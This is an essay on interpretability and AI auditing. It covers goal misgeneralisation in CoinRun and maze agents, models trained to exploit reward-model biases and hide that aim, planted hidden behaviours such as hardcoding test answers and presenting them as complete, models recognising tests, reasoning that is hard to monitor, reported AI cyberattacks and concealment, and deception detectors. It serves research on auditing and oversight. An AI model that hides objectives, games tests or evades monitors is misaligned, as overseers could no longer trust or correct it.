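next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (time step)² × acceleration

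In the network given only two positions, the force, which determines the acceleration, could be read almost perfectly from the network's activity, with an R² of about 0.999. In the network given 100 positions, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse became readable, with an R² of about 0.998. This second network seems to have worked more like the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them. It also made better predictions, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

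Newton's law better explains why planets move as they do, but the ellipse was the better solution to the task these networks faced, so it would have been a mistake to look for the deepest true theory inside the most accurate network. Liu and colleagues obtained the Newtonian network by shortening the context, because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. Their evidence comes entirely from linear decoding, so it doesn't show that either network used the quantities it represented.

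Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on the board game Othello. After further training to reconstruct the board, the networks' reconstructions were often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks tended to treat different positions alike if the same moves were legal in both. This seems to conflict with Shai's finding that a network distinguishes between situations with the same next-token probabilities. Both findings could hold if the distinctions exist in earlier layers and disappear before the output, as they did for the XOR process, because further training could then easily miss them.

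### Sums from partial rules

Addition, Marr's own example, has as clear a specification as any function. Small networks trained only on modular addition use waves, which suit the repeating structure of remainders. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) concludes that language models instead do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a partial rule.

For example, to solve 47 + 38, one rule might favour answers in the eighties, because one number is in the high forties and the other in the high thirties. Another might favour answers that end in 5, because the last digits are 7 and 8. Neither rule performs addition, but 85 is the only number that satisfies both. A system with enough such rules could be right most of the time without carrying a digit.

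The individual rules are less tidy than this. One neuron in the study belongs to two categories, one for results that match the pattern 005 and one for results from 4 to 6. The three numbers it promotes most are 5, 005 and 05, which fit these rules, but its top ten also includes 948, 891 and 324, which fit neither. A label such as "results from 4 to 6" therefore only roughly describes this neuron's effect, and other neurons have to cancel its errors.

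Marr's argument from the shopping bill applies equally to a machine that carries digits, a network that rotates points on a circle and a model that combines rough guesses, so it can't show which mechanism a system uses. The specification is still useful, because researchers can't classify a neuron as favouring certain results without knowing the correct result. Vafa and colleagues regard the arithmetic study as support for their view that accurate models can rely on task-specific rules instead of one general law.

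### Deriving mistakes from next-word prediction

The correct answer to a sum or a puzzle does not show which mistakes a model will make. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that to understand a language model, one should consider the problem that training forced it to solve, which depends on the training task, the training text and the model's architecture. This is a computational-level account in Marr's terms, but its standard is next-word prediction rather than the answer the user wants.

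One of its examples is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". The decoding procedure is the same for every text, so someone who follows it should do no worse on an unusual sentence. But a system built to predict likely text may do worse, because the likely continuation can differ from the correct one. In the letter-counting experiment that Ku and colleagues reported, GPT-4 likewise did far better when the answer was 30, a common number, than when it was 29.

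This norm also changes what counts as success. *Embers of Autoregression* calls it remarkable that a system for predicting the next word can decode rot-13 or form acronyms at all, even imperfectly. The same performance would count as a failure if it were judged only on correct answers.

The norm predicts where errors should occur but explains little about how they arise. GPT-4 might misread the list and then fall back on common numbers, or it might never count and just produce a plausible number. Either would make it favour 30. The norm can also go out of date. Developers now reward many models for correct solutions as well as training them to predict text, so those models' errors need not follow the same pattern.

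### Using an ideal solution to decide what to look for

Linear regression and similar decoding methods can find only quantities that a researcher has thought to look for. Nobody would have searched a transformer for points on a slice of a quantum state, or for a particular fractal, without an argument that an ideal predictor needs them. This is the most practical reason so far to want a normative account. A normative account can also supply competing hypotheses, for example that the network uses forces or that it uses ellipses, which fit the same accurate predictions but imply different activity inside the network.

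This approach will be harder to apply to ordinary text. In most of these experiments, the researchers designed the process that generated the data, so they could calculate the ideal beliefs. Nobody knows the hidden process behind human writing. Shai and colleagues expect that beliefs about that process would need more dimensions than a model's activity has, so the model would have to compress them. The theory doesn't yet predict what the model would discard.

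A derived hypothesis also carries the risk Olah warned about, that people tend to find support for an idea they already consider plausible. Balcells and colleagues caution that linear regression can recover apparent structure from activity that doesn't encode it, especially when the structure has few dimensions. Kalburge and Lengyel's copycat is a good safeguard because it shows what the measurements would look like if the network had ignored the ideal solution. Without such a comparison, the earlier finding that ideal beliefs could be recovered from these networks had looked like evidence that the networks computed them.

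## CoinRun: an agent that learned a different goal from the intended one

Newton's forces and Kepler's ellipses both accurately predicted the planets' motion, so it made little practical difference which one a network used. The difference matters more for a system that acts, because two solutions that do equally well in training can lead to different actions later. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game.

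In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past pits, saws and moving enemies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by the game's designers, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, says the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Only the coin earns a reward. The player is an agent, a neural network that receives the screen image and chooses a move. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which makes moves that led to reward more likely. A program generates the levels, so memorising a few routes isn't enough.

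### What happened when the coin moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and was worth 10 points. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin was placed at random within reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

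The coin experiment shows goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue an unintended goal. In a failure of capability, the agent instead dies or gets stuck. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the experiment as its example of goal misgeneralisation.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested its agent on 50,000 altered levels. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent probably ran into most of its coins by chance. In one level, the agent ended up jumping against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

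A little variety in the coin's position during training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agent then handled coins placed anywhere.

To say that the original agent had a goal at all, one needs evidence that it wasn't just behaving erratically. Langosco and colleagues compare the explanation that an agent is heading for something on a list of possible goals with the explanation that it follows arbitrary rules about what to do in each situation. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid, with every open square on the list. The goal explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led straight to the goal's old position and 0.07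 for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation can identify a wrong goal only if someone has already thought to list it.

### Is a wall detector a fault?

Suppose a researcher looks inside a CoinRun agent and finds a part that detects the right-hand wall and makes the agent run towards it. Nobody has reported exactly this. Langosco's agent had a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses the moves. In 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. But when the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The actor therefore seems to have learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. A wall detector that drives movement is still a useful example, because the verdict on it depends on the standard and on the training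 levels:

| Standard | Coin always at the end in training | Coin moved in a few training levels |
|---|---|---|
| Intended task | Defect | Defect |
| Training objective | Correct | Slightly too little reward |
| Best available solution | As good as a coin detector | Error |
| Function actually computed | No verdict | No verdict |

Judged against the intended task, the detector is a defect because it makes the agent miss coins that aren't at the end of the level. This judgment depends on the task including levels with such coins. The designers' description mentions only a coin at the end, and the detector does no harm on those levels.

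The detector is a correct solution under the training objective, since reaching the wall and reaching the coin earned the same 10 points on every training level. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) make a similar point about DQN, a reinforcement-learning method for Atari games. They argue that its goal at Marr's computational level is to maximise reward, not to learn about objects, in reply to critics who complained that it doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. They suggest that anyone who cares about objects could make discovering them part of the objective.

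CoinRun shows that this remedy may not be enough. The reward already depends on an object, the coin, and the agent still learned to ignore it. "Maximising reward" describes what training selects for, which may not be what the trained agent does on a new level. The agent does badly on the altered levels if it is scored by the formula "10 points for the coin". The detector is correct only when judged by the reward that training measured.

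The verdict by the best available solution depends on whether the training levels could have told the two goals apart. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define when a level can't do this. Let *R* be the true goal, *R*′ the wrong one, and *V* the expected reward from following a policy π, a rule for choosing moves, on a level θ. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the true one:

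argmax *V*(π; *R*′, θ) ⊆ argmax *V*(π; *R*, θ)

When the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent that heads for the wall there does as well as one that heads for the coin, so training doesn't favor either goal. Once some levels have the coin elsewhere, heading for the coin works better, and relying on a wall detector is an error.

An agent that learns the wrong goal can lose very little reward. If the coin is moved in 2% of levels and the agent still gets it by accident in 59% of those, it loses only about 0.8% of the total reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when levels that distinguish the two goals are rare enough, a policy can pursue the wrong one and still score close to the best possible. They propose concentrating training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have got. An ideal version of this method provably avoids the problem.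 The practical versions they tested were more robust than ordinary training, though some agents still learned the wrong goal.

A stricter version of this standard would count it as a mistake for the agent to pass a coin within easy reach, even though the training levels never showed whether the goal was to touch the coin or to reach the end. An ideal learner that had only seen coins at the end of levels would be unsure which goal was right. If it gave them equal odds and a coin lay on its way, running straight to the end would have a 50% chance of achieving the real goal, while touching the coin first and then running on would be certain to achieve it.

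If we described the function the agent actually computes, we would say that the agent goes right and avoids obstacles. This description would be accurate for both kinds of level, and nothing the agent does would count as an error under it.

### A wrong goal that looks like noise

These differences matter to an auditor who wants to know whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. An auditor who assumes that the agent is trying to get the coin would conclude from Armstrong's figures that it succeeds 59% of the time and fails the other 41% because it lacks skill in unfamiliar levels. The auditor would then naturally suggest more training, which could make the agent even better at running past coins. Considering the possibility that the agent simply heads to the right would let the auditor explain most of the successes and the failures together.

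Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues studied a CoinRun agent in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), before anyone had published the moved-coin experiment. Their colleagues included Olah, who advocates starting without a theory. The team traced the critic's estimate back to the objects on the screen that raised or lowered it, and found features for coins, saws, enemies and several kinds of wall, including a "long left-facing wall". They then explained the agent's failures, which occurred in about one level in 200. In one case, the agent failed because a moving enemy briefly hid a saw. In another, the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin, which raised the estimated chance of success from 95% to 98%.

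Hilton and colleagues call this second case a "hallucination", a term that presupposes a specification for the feature, as does any talk of a detector misfiring. They also had good causal evidence for some features. When they edited the network to make it blind to saws, the share of levels it lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. But the coin was at the end of all their levels, so their measurements could not distinguish an agent whose goal was the coin from one whose goal was to reach the end. The researchers who moved the coins later tested this published network too, and it also ran past the coins, although their levels came from a slightly different version of the game.

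Hilton and colleagues suggest that networks tend to develop understandable features for whatever varies in training. The layout of their levels varied, but the coin was always at the end. An auditor could therefore list what never varied in training and ask which other goals would have earned the same reward.

Researchers found a similar problem in the video game Pong, where the agent has to hit a ball past its opponent. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, and *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports an agent that used the paddle's position instead of the ball's to decide where to move. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), importance maps, which mark the parts of the screen that influence an agent, highlight the ball and both paddles. One would expect the same from an agent playing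 as intended. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) reports that such a map led outside reviewers to think the agent understood that it should return the ball past its opponent. When the opponent was hidden, the agent moved down and missed the ball.

The opposite mistake is to infer that an agent is misaligned just from a worse score in an altered game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* cautions that the agent may simply adapt badly. It helps to check whether the errors tend towards some other goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a grid that also contained a useless key. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, which most auditors would accept. But 75% of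 its wrong moves were towards the key, so its errors weren't random.

### No specification, no misalignment

An auditor who assumed no task would avoid the mistakes above but could not call any internal finding misaligned. A wall detector, for example, is what one would want in a game about reaching the end of the level.

In another of Langosco's experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The researchers say that this is goal misgeneralisation if the agent is meant to collect lines. But if it is meant to collect yellow things, it did well. More evidence about the network couldn't settle which verdict is right, because that depends on what somebody wants the agent to collect.

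This is the strongest support so far for the version of the weak claim that requires a task specification. The specification has to cover situations where the intended goal and rival goals lead to different actions. It doesn't need to include a reason for wanting coins, so this part of the argument doesn't support the middle claim.

### The maze network's two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internals of another of Langosco's agents. It was trained to reach a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top right corner.

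Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach it. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps to it. They conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

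The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to the maze. The researchers found that eleven of these channels tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in those eleven with activity from another maze and looked at the agent's preferred move where the routes divide. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. Moving the real cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must track it too.

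Someone who assumed that the agent had learned the intended task could have found the same eleven channels, confirmed their effect and concluded that the agent's goal was cheese. The finding about the channels would be correct, but the agent fails to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of these mazes. Finding the intended goal in a network doesn't rule out another goal. Mini and colleagues avoided this error because they already knew that the agent misgeneralised.

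An account of the best solution to the training mazes might have suggested the second goal in advance. In those mazes, an agent that headed for the top right and turned towards the cheese once it was near could do about as well as one that aimed for the cheese from the start. In other mazes, the first agent would show roughly the mixture of behaviour that Mini and colleagues observed. They formed their hypotheses differently, starting from the observed behaviour and a statement of which outcome was intended.

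### Recent attempts to read goals from the inside

Much of the later work on agents' internals examines how they plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the planning mechanism of a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and notes that earlier studies, including the one on mazes, had found concepts without analysing the learned algorithm. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) decodes another Sokoban agent's plans and reports that they often contain mistakes. These count as mistakes only if the agent is supposed to solve the puzzle, which both studies assume.

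*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) comes closer to an audit. It describes an agent trained to reach a goal square and avoid lava, which were always in the same places. The agent's policy was a decision tree, a series of simple tests that a person can read. The tree showed that the agent had learned only this layout, and later tests with the goal and lava moved confirmed it. An auditor would want this order, with the internal finding first and the behaviour as a check. However, the agent got stuck in the new layouts, which by Langosco's distinction looks more like a failure of capability than the skilful pursuit of another goal. Also, few agents have policies that a person can read.

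Of the recent studies, Arghal and colleagues' comes closest to starting with a normative account. They calculated the best moves on each grid and compared them with the language model's moves. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid, which was about 70% accurate. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. So a move that looks aimless may be sensible for a system with a poor map, when judged against the best available solution.

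That percentage probably overstates how many errors the map explains, because with only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Patching a single layer at the positions they had decoded also failed to change the model's behaviour, so they haven't shown that the model uses the decoded map. And because they specified the goal in the prompt, their method tests how well a model pursues a known goal, whereas an auditor may have to discover an unknown one.

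Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, try to predict unknown goals from training history rather than from internals. They trained 108 maze agents to seek objects such as a red cross, most in two stages with different targets, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object predicted with 89.73% accuracy which object in a pair the agent would choose more often, even though training had never involved such choices. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. Their model of these preferences starts from what would have earned reward in each stage, much as a normative account would, but needs further assumptions about which features a network treats as similar.

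Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that researchers can read goals from a network's internals at all. They argue that different networks may pursue the same goal in different ways, and that part of a goal may lie outside the network. For example, a mouse that looks only for something yellow is still looking for cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing around. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given the networks' raw parameters could not identify which task each had learned.

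The experiment is weak evidence against studies like Mini's, which measured activity in one network and changed it to see the effect. The mouse example is a better argument. While the coin is always at the end of the level, no fact about the world distinguishes an agent that seeks coins from one that seeks the ends of levels, and a researcher has to decide which differences between goals are worth testing.

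In CoinRun, developers can test which goal an agent learned by moving the coin. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) consider cases where no such test is possible. They imagine a system that answers questions about the weather, including some whose answers its developers can't observe. One possible agent honestly reports what it believes, and another gives the answer that the developers would judge to be true. If the developers' feedback is always correct in training, both agents get perfect scores. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. The theorem doesn't show that the other agent is likely, but it means that developers can know exactly which goal they want, give perfect feedback, and still be unable to tell from the training results which goal the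 agent learned.

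## Auditing a language model trained to have a hidden objective

Friedl's theorem concerns what developers can learn from training results, but an auditor can also study the finished model. To test how well this works, researchers can deliberately train a model to have a hidden objective, then ask people who don't know the objective to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

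Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models. A reward model is a second network that scores a chatbot's answers during training, in place of human judges, and its scores don't always match what people want. If it gives recipes extra credit for containing chocolate, a chatbot trained on its scores may start adding chocolate where it doesn't belong. The researchers first trained their model on synthetic documents that described a list of such biases, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited biases that the second stage had never rewarded, so it had apparently learned a general aim of exploiting these biases, not just a few specific habits. The researchers then trained it to conceal that aim.

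Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four blinded teams found the objective. The successful teams could study the model's internal activity and training data as well as its behaviour, while the fourth could only talk to it. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. One behavioural technique was to make the model write the user's next message, because a model trained to hide something as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. A simple way to study the internal activity is to look for active concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) note in *Would this change your answer?* that strategies like this work on the models from Marks's study.

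This exercise required a specification at several points. Calling a feature of the reward model a bias means comparing the model's scores with what people want from an answer. The investigators needed a similar idea of a good answer to recognise that chocolate is a clue in a fish soup recipe but ordinary in a brownie recipe. The organisers also needed a description of the objective to decide which teams had found it.

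The investigators also had to work out what the model's errors had in common, which a task specification doesn't cover. Judged by the intended task, chocolate in a soup and a pointless compliment to the user are unrelated. They become a single finding only when someone notices that a reward model would score both highly. In Marr's terms, the teams had to find the problem that the model's strange answers solved well. This account is normative, with the training objective as its standard. It supports the middle claim better than CoinRun did, where one could see the wrong goal from where the agent ran. The support is limited because the account shows only that the answers are right for someone who wants a high score. One can accept it without deciding whether anyone should want one.

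### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so researchers have since turned to AI investigators. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours instilled in one of four ways. The behaviours range from serious ones, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, to odd ones, such as growing defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects.

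The researchers planted the behaviour in half of the models by training them on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it. They trained the rest on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved this way. They then trained every model not to confess. Some models only imitated transcripts with the confessions removed, while others learned by a method called KTO, which also penalises the original confessions.

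The investigator was Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and the researchers gave it one further tool at a time. At the end it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
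| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target model raw text to continue, without marking who is speaking. Prefilling makes the target begin its reply with chosen words. Neither technique helped when the investigator had to use it alone, but the investigator did better when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for it.

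Tools that read or changed the target's internal activity did less well. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and were not trained with KTO, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained with KTO, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and were then trained with KTO, no tool of any kind raised it by more than 2.1 points.

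Access to a model's internals did sometimes help the investigator. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into separate features that a person can try to label. Features for AI governance and criticism of government had led the investigator to ask about AI policy. However, it found the same behaviour in 15 attempts by prefilling with a helper model, without looking inside the target.

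Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence often did not lead to a correct guess. One target model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases and presenting the result as a complete solution. The sparse autoencoder pointed to programming competitions, but the investigators then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Jonas and Kording could likewise have searched their microprocessor for adders if they had known to look for them. An investigator who began with a specification of a correct program, which has to work on inputs outside the tests, might have known what to check. Steering, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity, caused a different problem. Models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they didn't have, and the investigators followed these false leads.

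The benchmark scores an audit by whether it finds the planted behaviour, which isn't the same as finding something wrong. Llama had quirks before the researchers altered it, and Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may report those instead. An investigator who found only a genuine flaw among these quirks would get no credit. But finding one of the 14 planted behaviours, flattering the user "in a sensible and appropriate way", counts as a success whether or not anyone objects to it. The benchmark also doesn't penalise the nine other guesses, although in a real audit each could be a false accusation.

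### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Researchers call a model altered in this way a model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, argue that a good one should show the planted behaviour but otherwise keep the original model's abilities, and write and compute much as the original does. They re-examined 80 published models that follow hidden rules, for example about whether to buy a car. On average, these models kept only 85.7% of the original's conversation score, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's.

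Wang and colleagues then retrained the 80 models on the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers, which repaired much of the damage. They also tested the logit lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a network into the words it favours. The tool tended to improve most at recovering the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In another published collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). A tool may therefore fail a test because the model is damaged. Training on synthetic documents can also leave obvious traces that make a tool look better than it is.

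Wang and colleagues also built their own model organisms with medical biases, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. To check that they had planted a bias, they compared how often the model chose the biased answer with and without the relevant detail in the case description.

Calling this a bias requires some care, because rheumatoid arthritis is more common in women, and a good doctor takes that into account. If a woman's symptoms fit rheumatoid arthritis and one other disease equally well, and rheumatoid arthritis is three times as common as the other disease among women, the probability that she has rheumatoid arthritis is 0.75. If her symptoms are instead 20 times as likely with the other disease, the probability falls to 3/23, or about 0.13, and diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis is a mistake.

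An auditor might find a part of the network through which the patient's sex affects the diagnosis. An answer key shows which diagnoses are wrong, but the auditor also needs to know how much influence that part should have. To work that out, the auditor needs an account of how a doctor should combine symptoms with the frequency of diseases, which is the kind of argument the middle claim requires.

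Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(10, 2). The function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had apparently caused the error. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only one of 30 responses.

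The researchers collected many such cases. They showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was 15 points or less. Opus could also consult one of three tools that read the target's activity: a sparse autoencoder or one of two systems that describe activity in words. Opus did no better with any of these tools than with the transcript alone, whether the target was Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

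Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier audits to where the evidence lies. A planted behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas a natural behaviour usually depends on something in the prompt, so the tools report concepts already visible to Opus. Their output rarely shows how those concepts are related. For edits that did change the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

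The result doesn't count against activation patching or circuit analysis, because the researchers allowed Opus only to read the target's activity. Changing that activity would have come too close to running the experiment whose outcome Opus had to predict. The test also used questions that anyone with access to the model could answer by editing the prompt, whereas interpretability would be most valuable where no such check exists. Still, there is little reason to trust tools on uncheckable questions if they don't help with checkable ones.

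This test only sometimes needs a standard of correctness. The randomNum case needs one because someone has to know the true range. In another case, a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline. The researchers could measure how often that happened without deciding whether it was a mistake. They needed only a precise description of the behaviour, which is all the weak claim requires on its more modest reading.

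### Audits of the developers' own models

System cards are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic used interpretability tools in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 to study questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspects it is being tested without saying so, or whether it is thinking about how its answer will be graded. Anthropic mostly hedges about how far to trust the results.

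*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explains that the model had simply become much better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic therefore steered the model's internal activity to suppress this awareness, so that the auditors could see how the model behaved without it.

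The score of 0% was correct by the specification of the tests. But developers also want good behaviour outside tests, and they had sampled only situations that the model could recognise as tests, much as CoinRun's training levels always had the coin at the end. Recognising a test is not in itself a fault, since the model is right about its situation. An auditor still needs to know that the model can do this, because it makes test results weaker evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

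Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable substitute for examining its internals. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Lindsey also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems launched cyberattacks on real targets or tried to hide that they had done something forbidden. When somebody has forbidden an action, it is easy to say what the model did wrong but difficult to find out why it did it. Lindsey says the reason often depends on what the model was "thinking" or on which features of the situation influenced it.

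### Can a constitution define an error?

No rule forbids most of the things a general assistant might do wrong. The obvious place to look for a specification is the developer's own account of how the model should behave. Anthropic's *Alignment* page states the aim of building models that are helpful, honest and harmless, and adds that the team works on an "ideal persona" for Claude. Developers also write longer documents called constitutions or model specifications. Anthropic's constitution sets out how Claude should act and why, so it contains something like a normative account as well as instructions.

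Such documents already affect training. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a method that teaches models what their specification says, which improves how they generalise from later alignment training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour. Training directly on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. This suggests that reasons help shape a model, but it doesn't show that an explanation of the model's internals has to include them.

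As a task specification, "helpful, honest and harmless" is far less precise than a table of sums. The behaviours in AuditBench give an idea of how far it goes:

- One model invents citations, which is plainly an error because it is dishonest.
- Another becomes drastically more peppy as a conversation goes on. Nothing in the three words settles whether that is wrong.
- A third withholds information from users who might harm animals. This could be harmless and unhelpful at the same time, so the principles conflict.
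- A fourth gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally. Any single reply might be acceptable, and the fault appears only when one compares users.

A longer document can settle more of these cases by giving examples and ranking its principles. It will still leave gaps, because nobody can list every conversation in advance, and words such as "harm" need interpretation each time.

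If the document doesn't cover a behavior, the auditor should describe what the model does and when, and leave the verdict to whoever is responsible for the document. An auditor who judged the behavior by personal taste would be reporting their own preferences. If principles in the document conflict, the auditor can give the verdict under each one and note which ranks higher, if the document ranks them.

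An auditor can also specify a comparison without specifying a correct answer. Few people could define perfect feedback on a research proposal, but most would agree that it shouldn't depend on the author's employer. The auditor can give the model the same proposal with different employers listed and check whether the feedback changes. To choose such comparisons, the auditor needs to know what the feedback is for. If it is meant to help the author improve the proposal, the author's experience may matter, but their employer shouldn't.

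Auditing a model against its constitution doesn't help if the constitution itself is the problem. If a constitution told a model to favour its developer's products, auditors using it would count biased recommendations as correct. To object to them, they would need another standard, such as the user's interests or the law.

### No agreed cases of deception

Honesty is especially important to auditors, because a dishonest model can spoil their other tests. Many researchers hope to build a detector that recognises deception from a model's internal activity. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) point out in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that validating such a detector requires examples that are clearly deceptive or clearly honest, and they argue that researchers don't yet have suitable ones. They focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give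 someone a false belief to achieve some outcome.

They adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape alone. An opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. Only the poker player's deception is strategic, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

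A harder case is a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have been planning to conceal its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of describing some people harshly. Either way, an auditor can tell from the task specification alone that the summaries are unfair, but whether they are deceptive depends on how the model produced them.

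Roleplay causes similar trouble. In one honesty test, a prompt casts the model as a secret agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied in character, but it also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. It may have been writing a lying character, as a novelist does, rather than trying to deceive the user.

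A prompt may also change what a model believes. After Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. They think its belief about its identity had changed, in which case it was being honest when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement was false.

These decisions can determine whether a detector seems to work. Suppose a test contains 50 honest transcripts, 40 roleplay transcripts and 10 transcripts with strategic lies, and a detector flags only the strategic lies. The detector makes no errors if roleplay doesn't count as deception, but it misses 40 of the 50 deceptive transcripts if roleplay does count.

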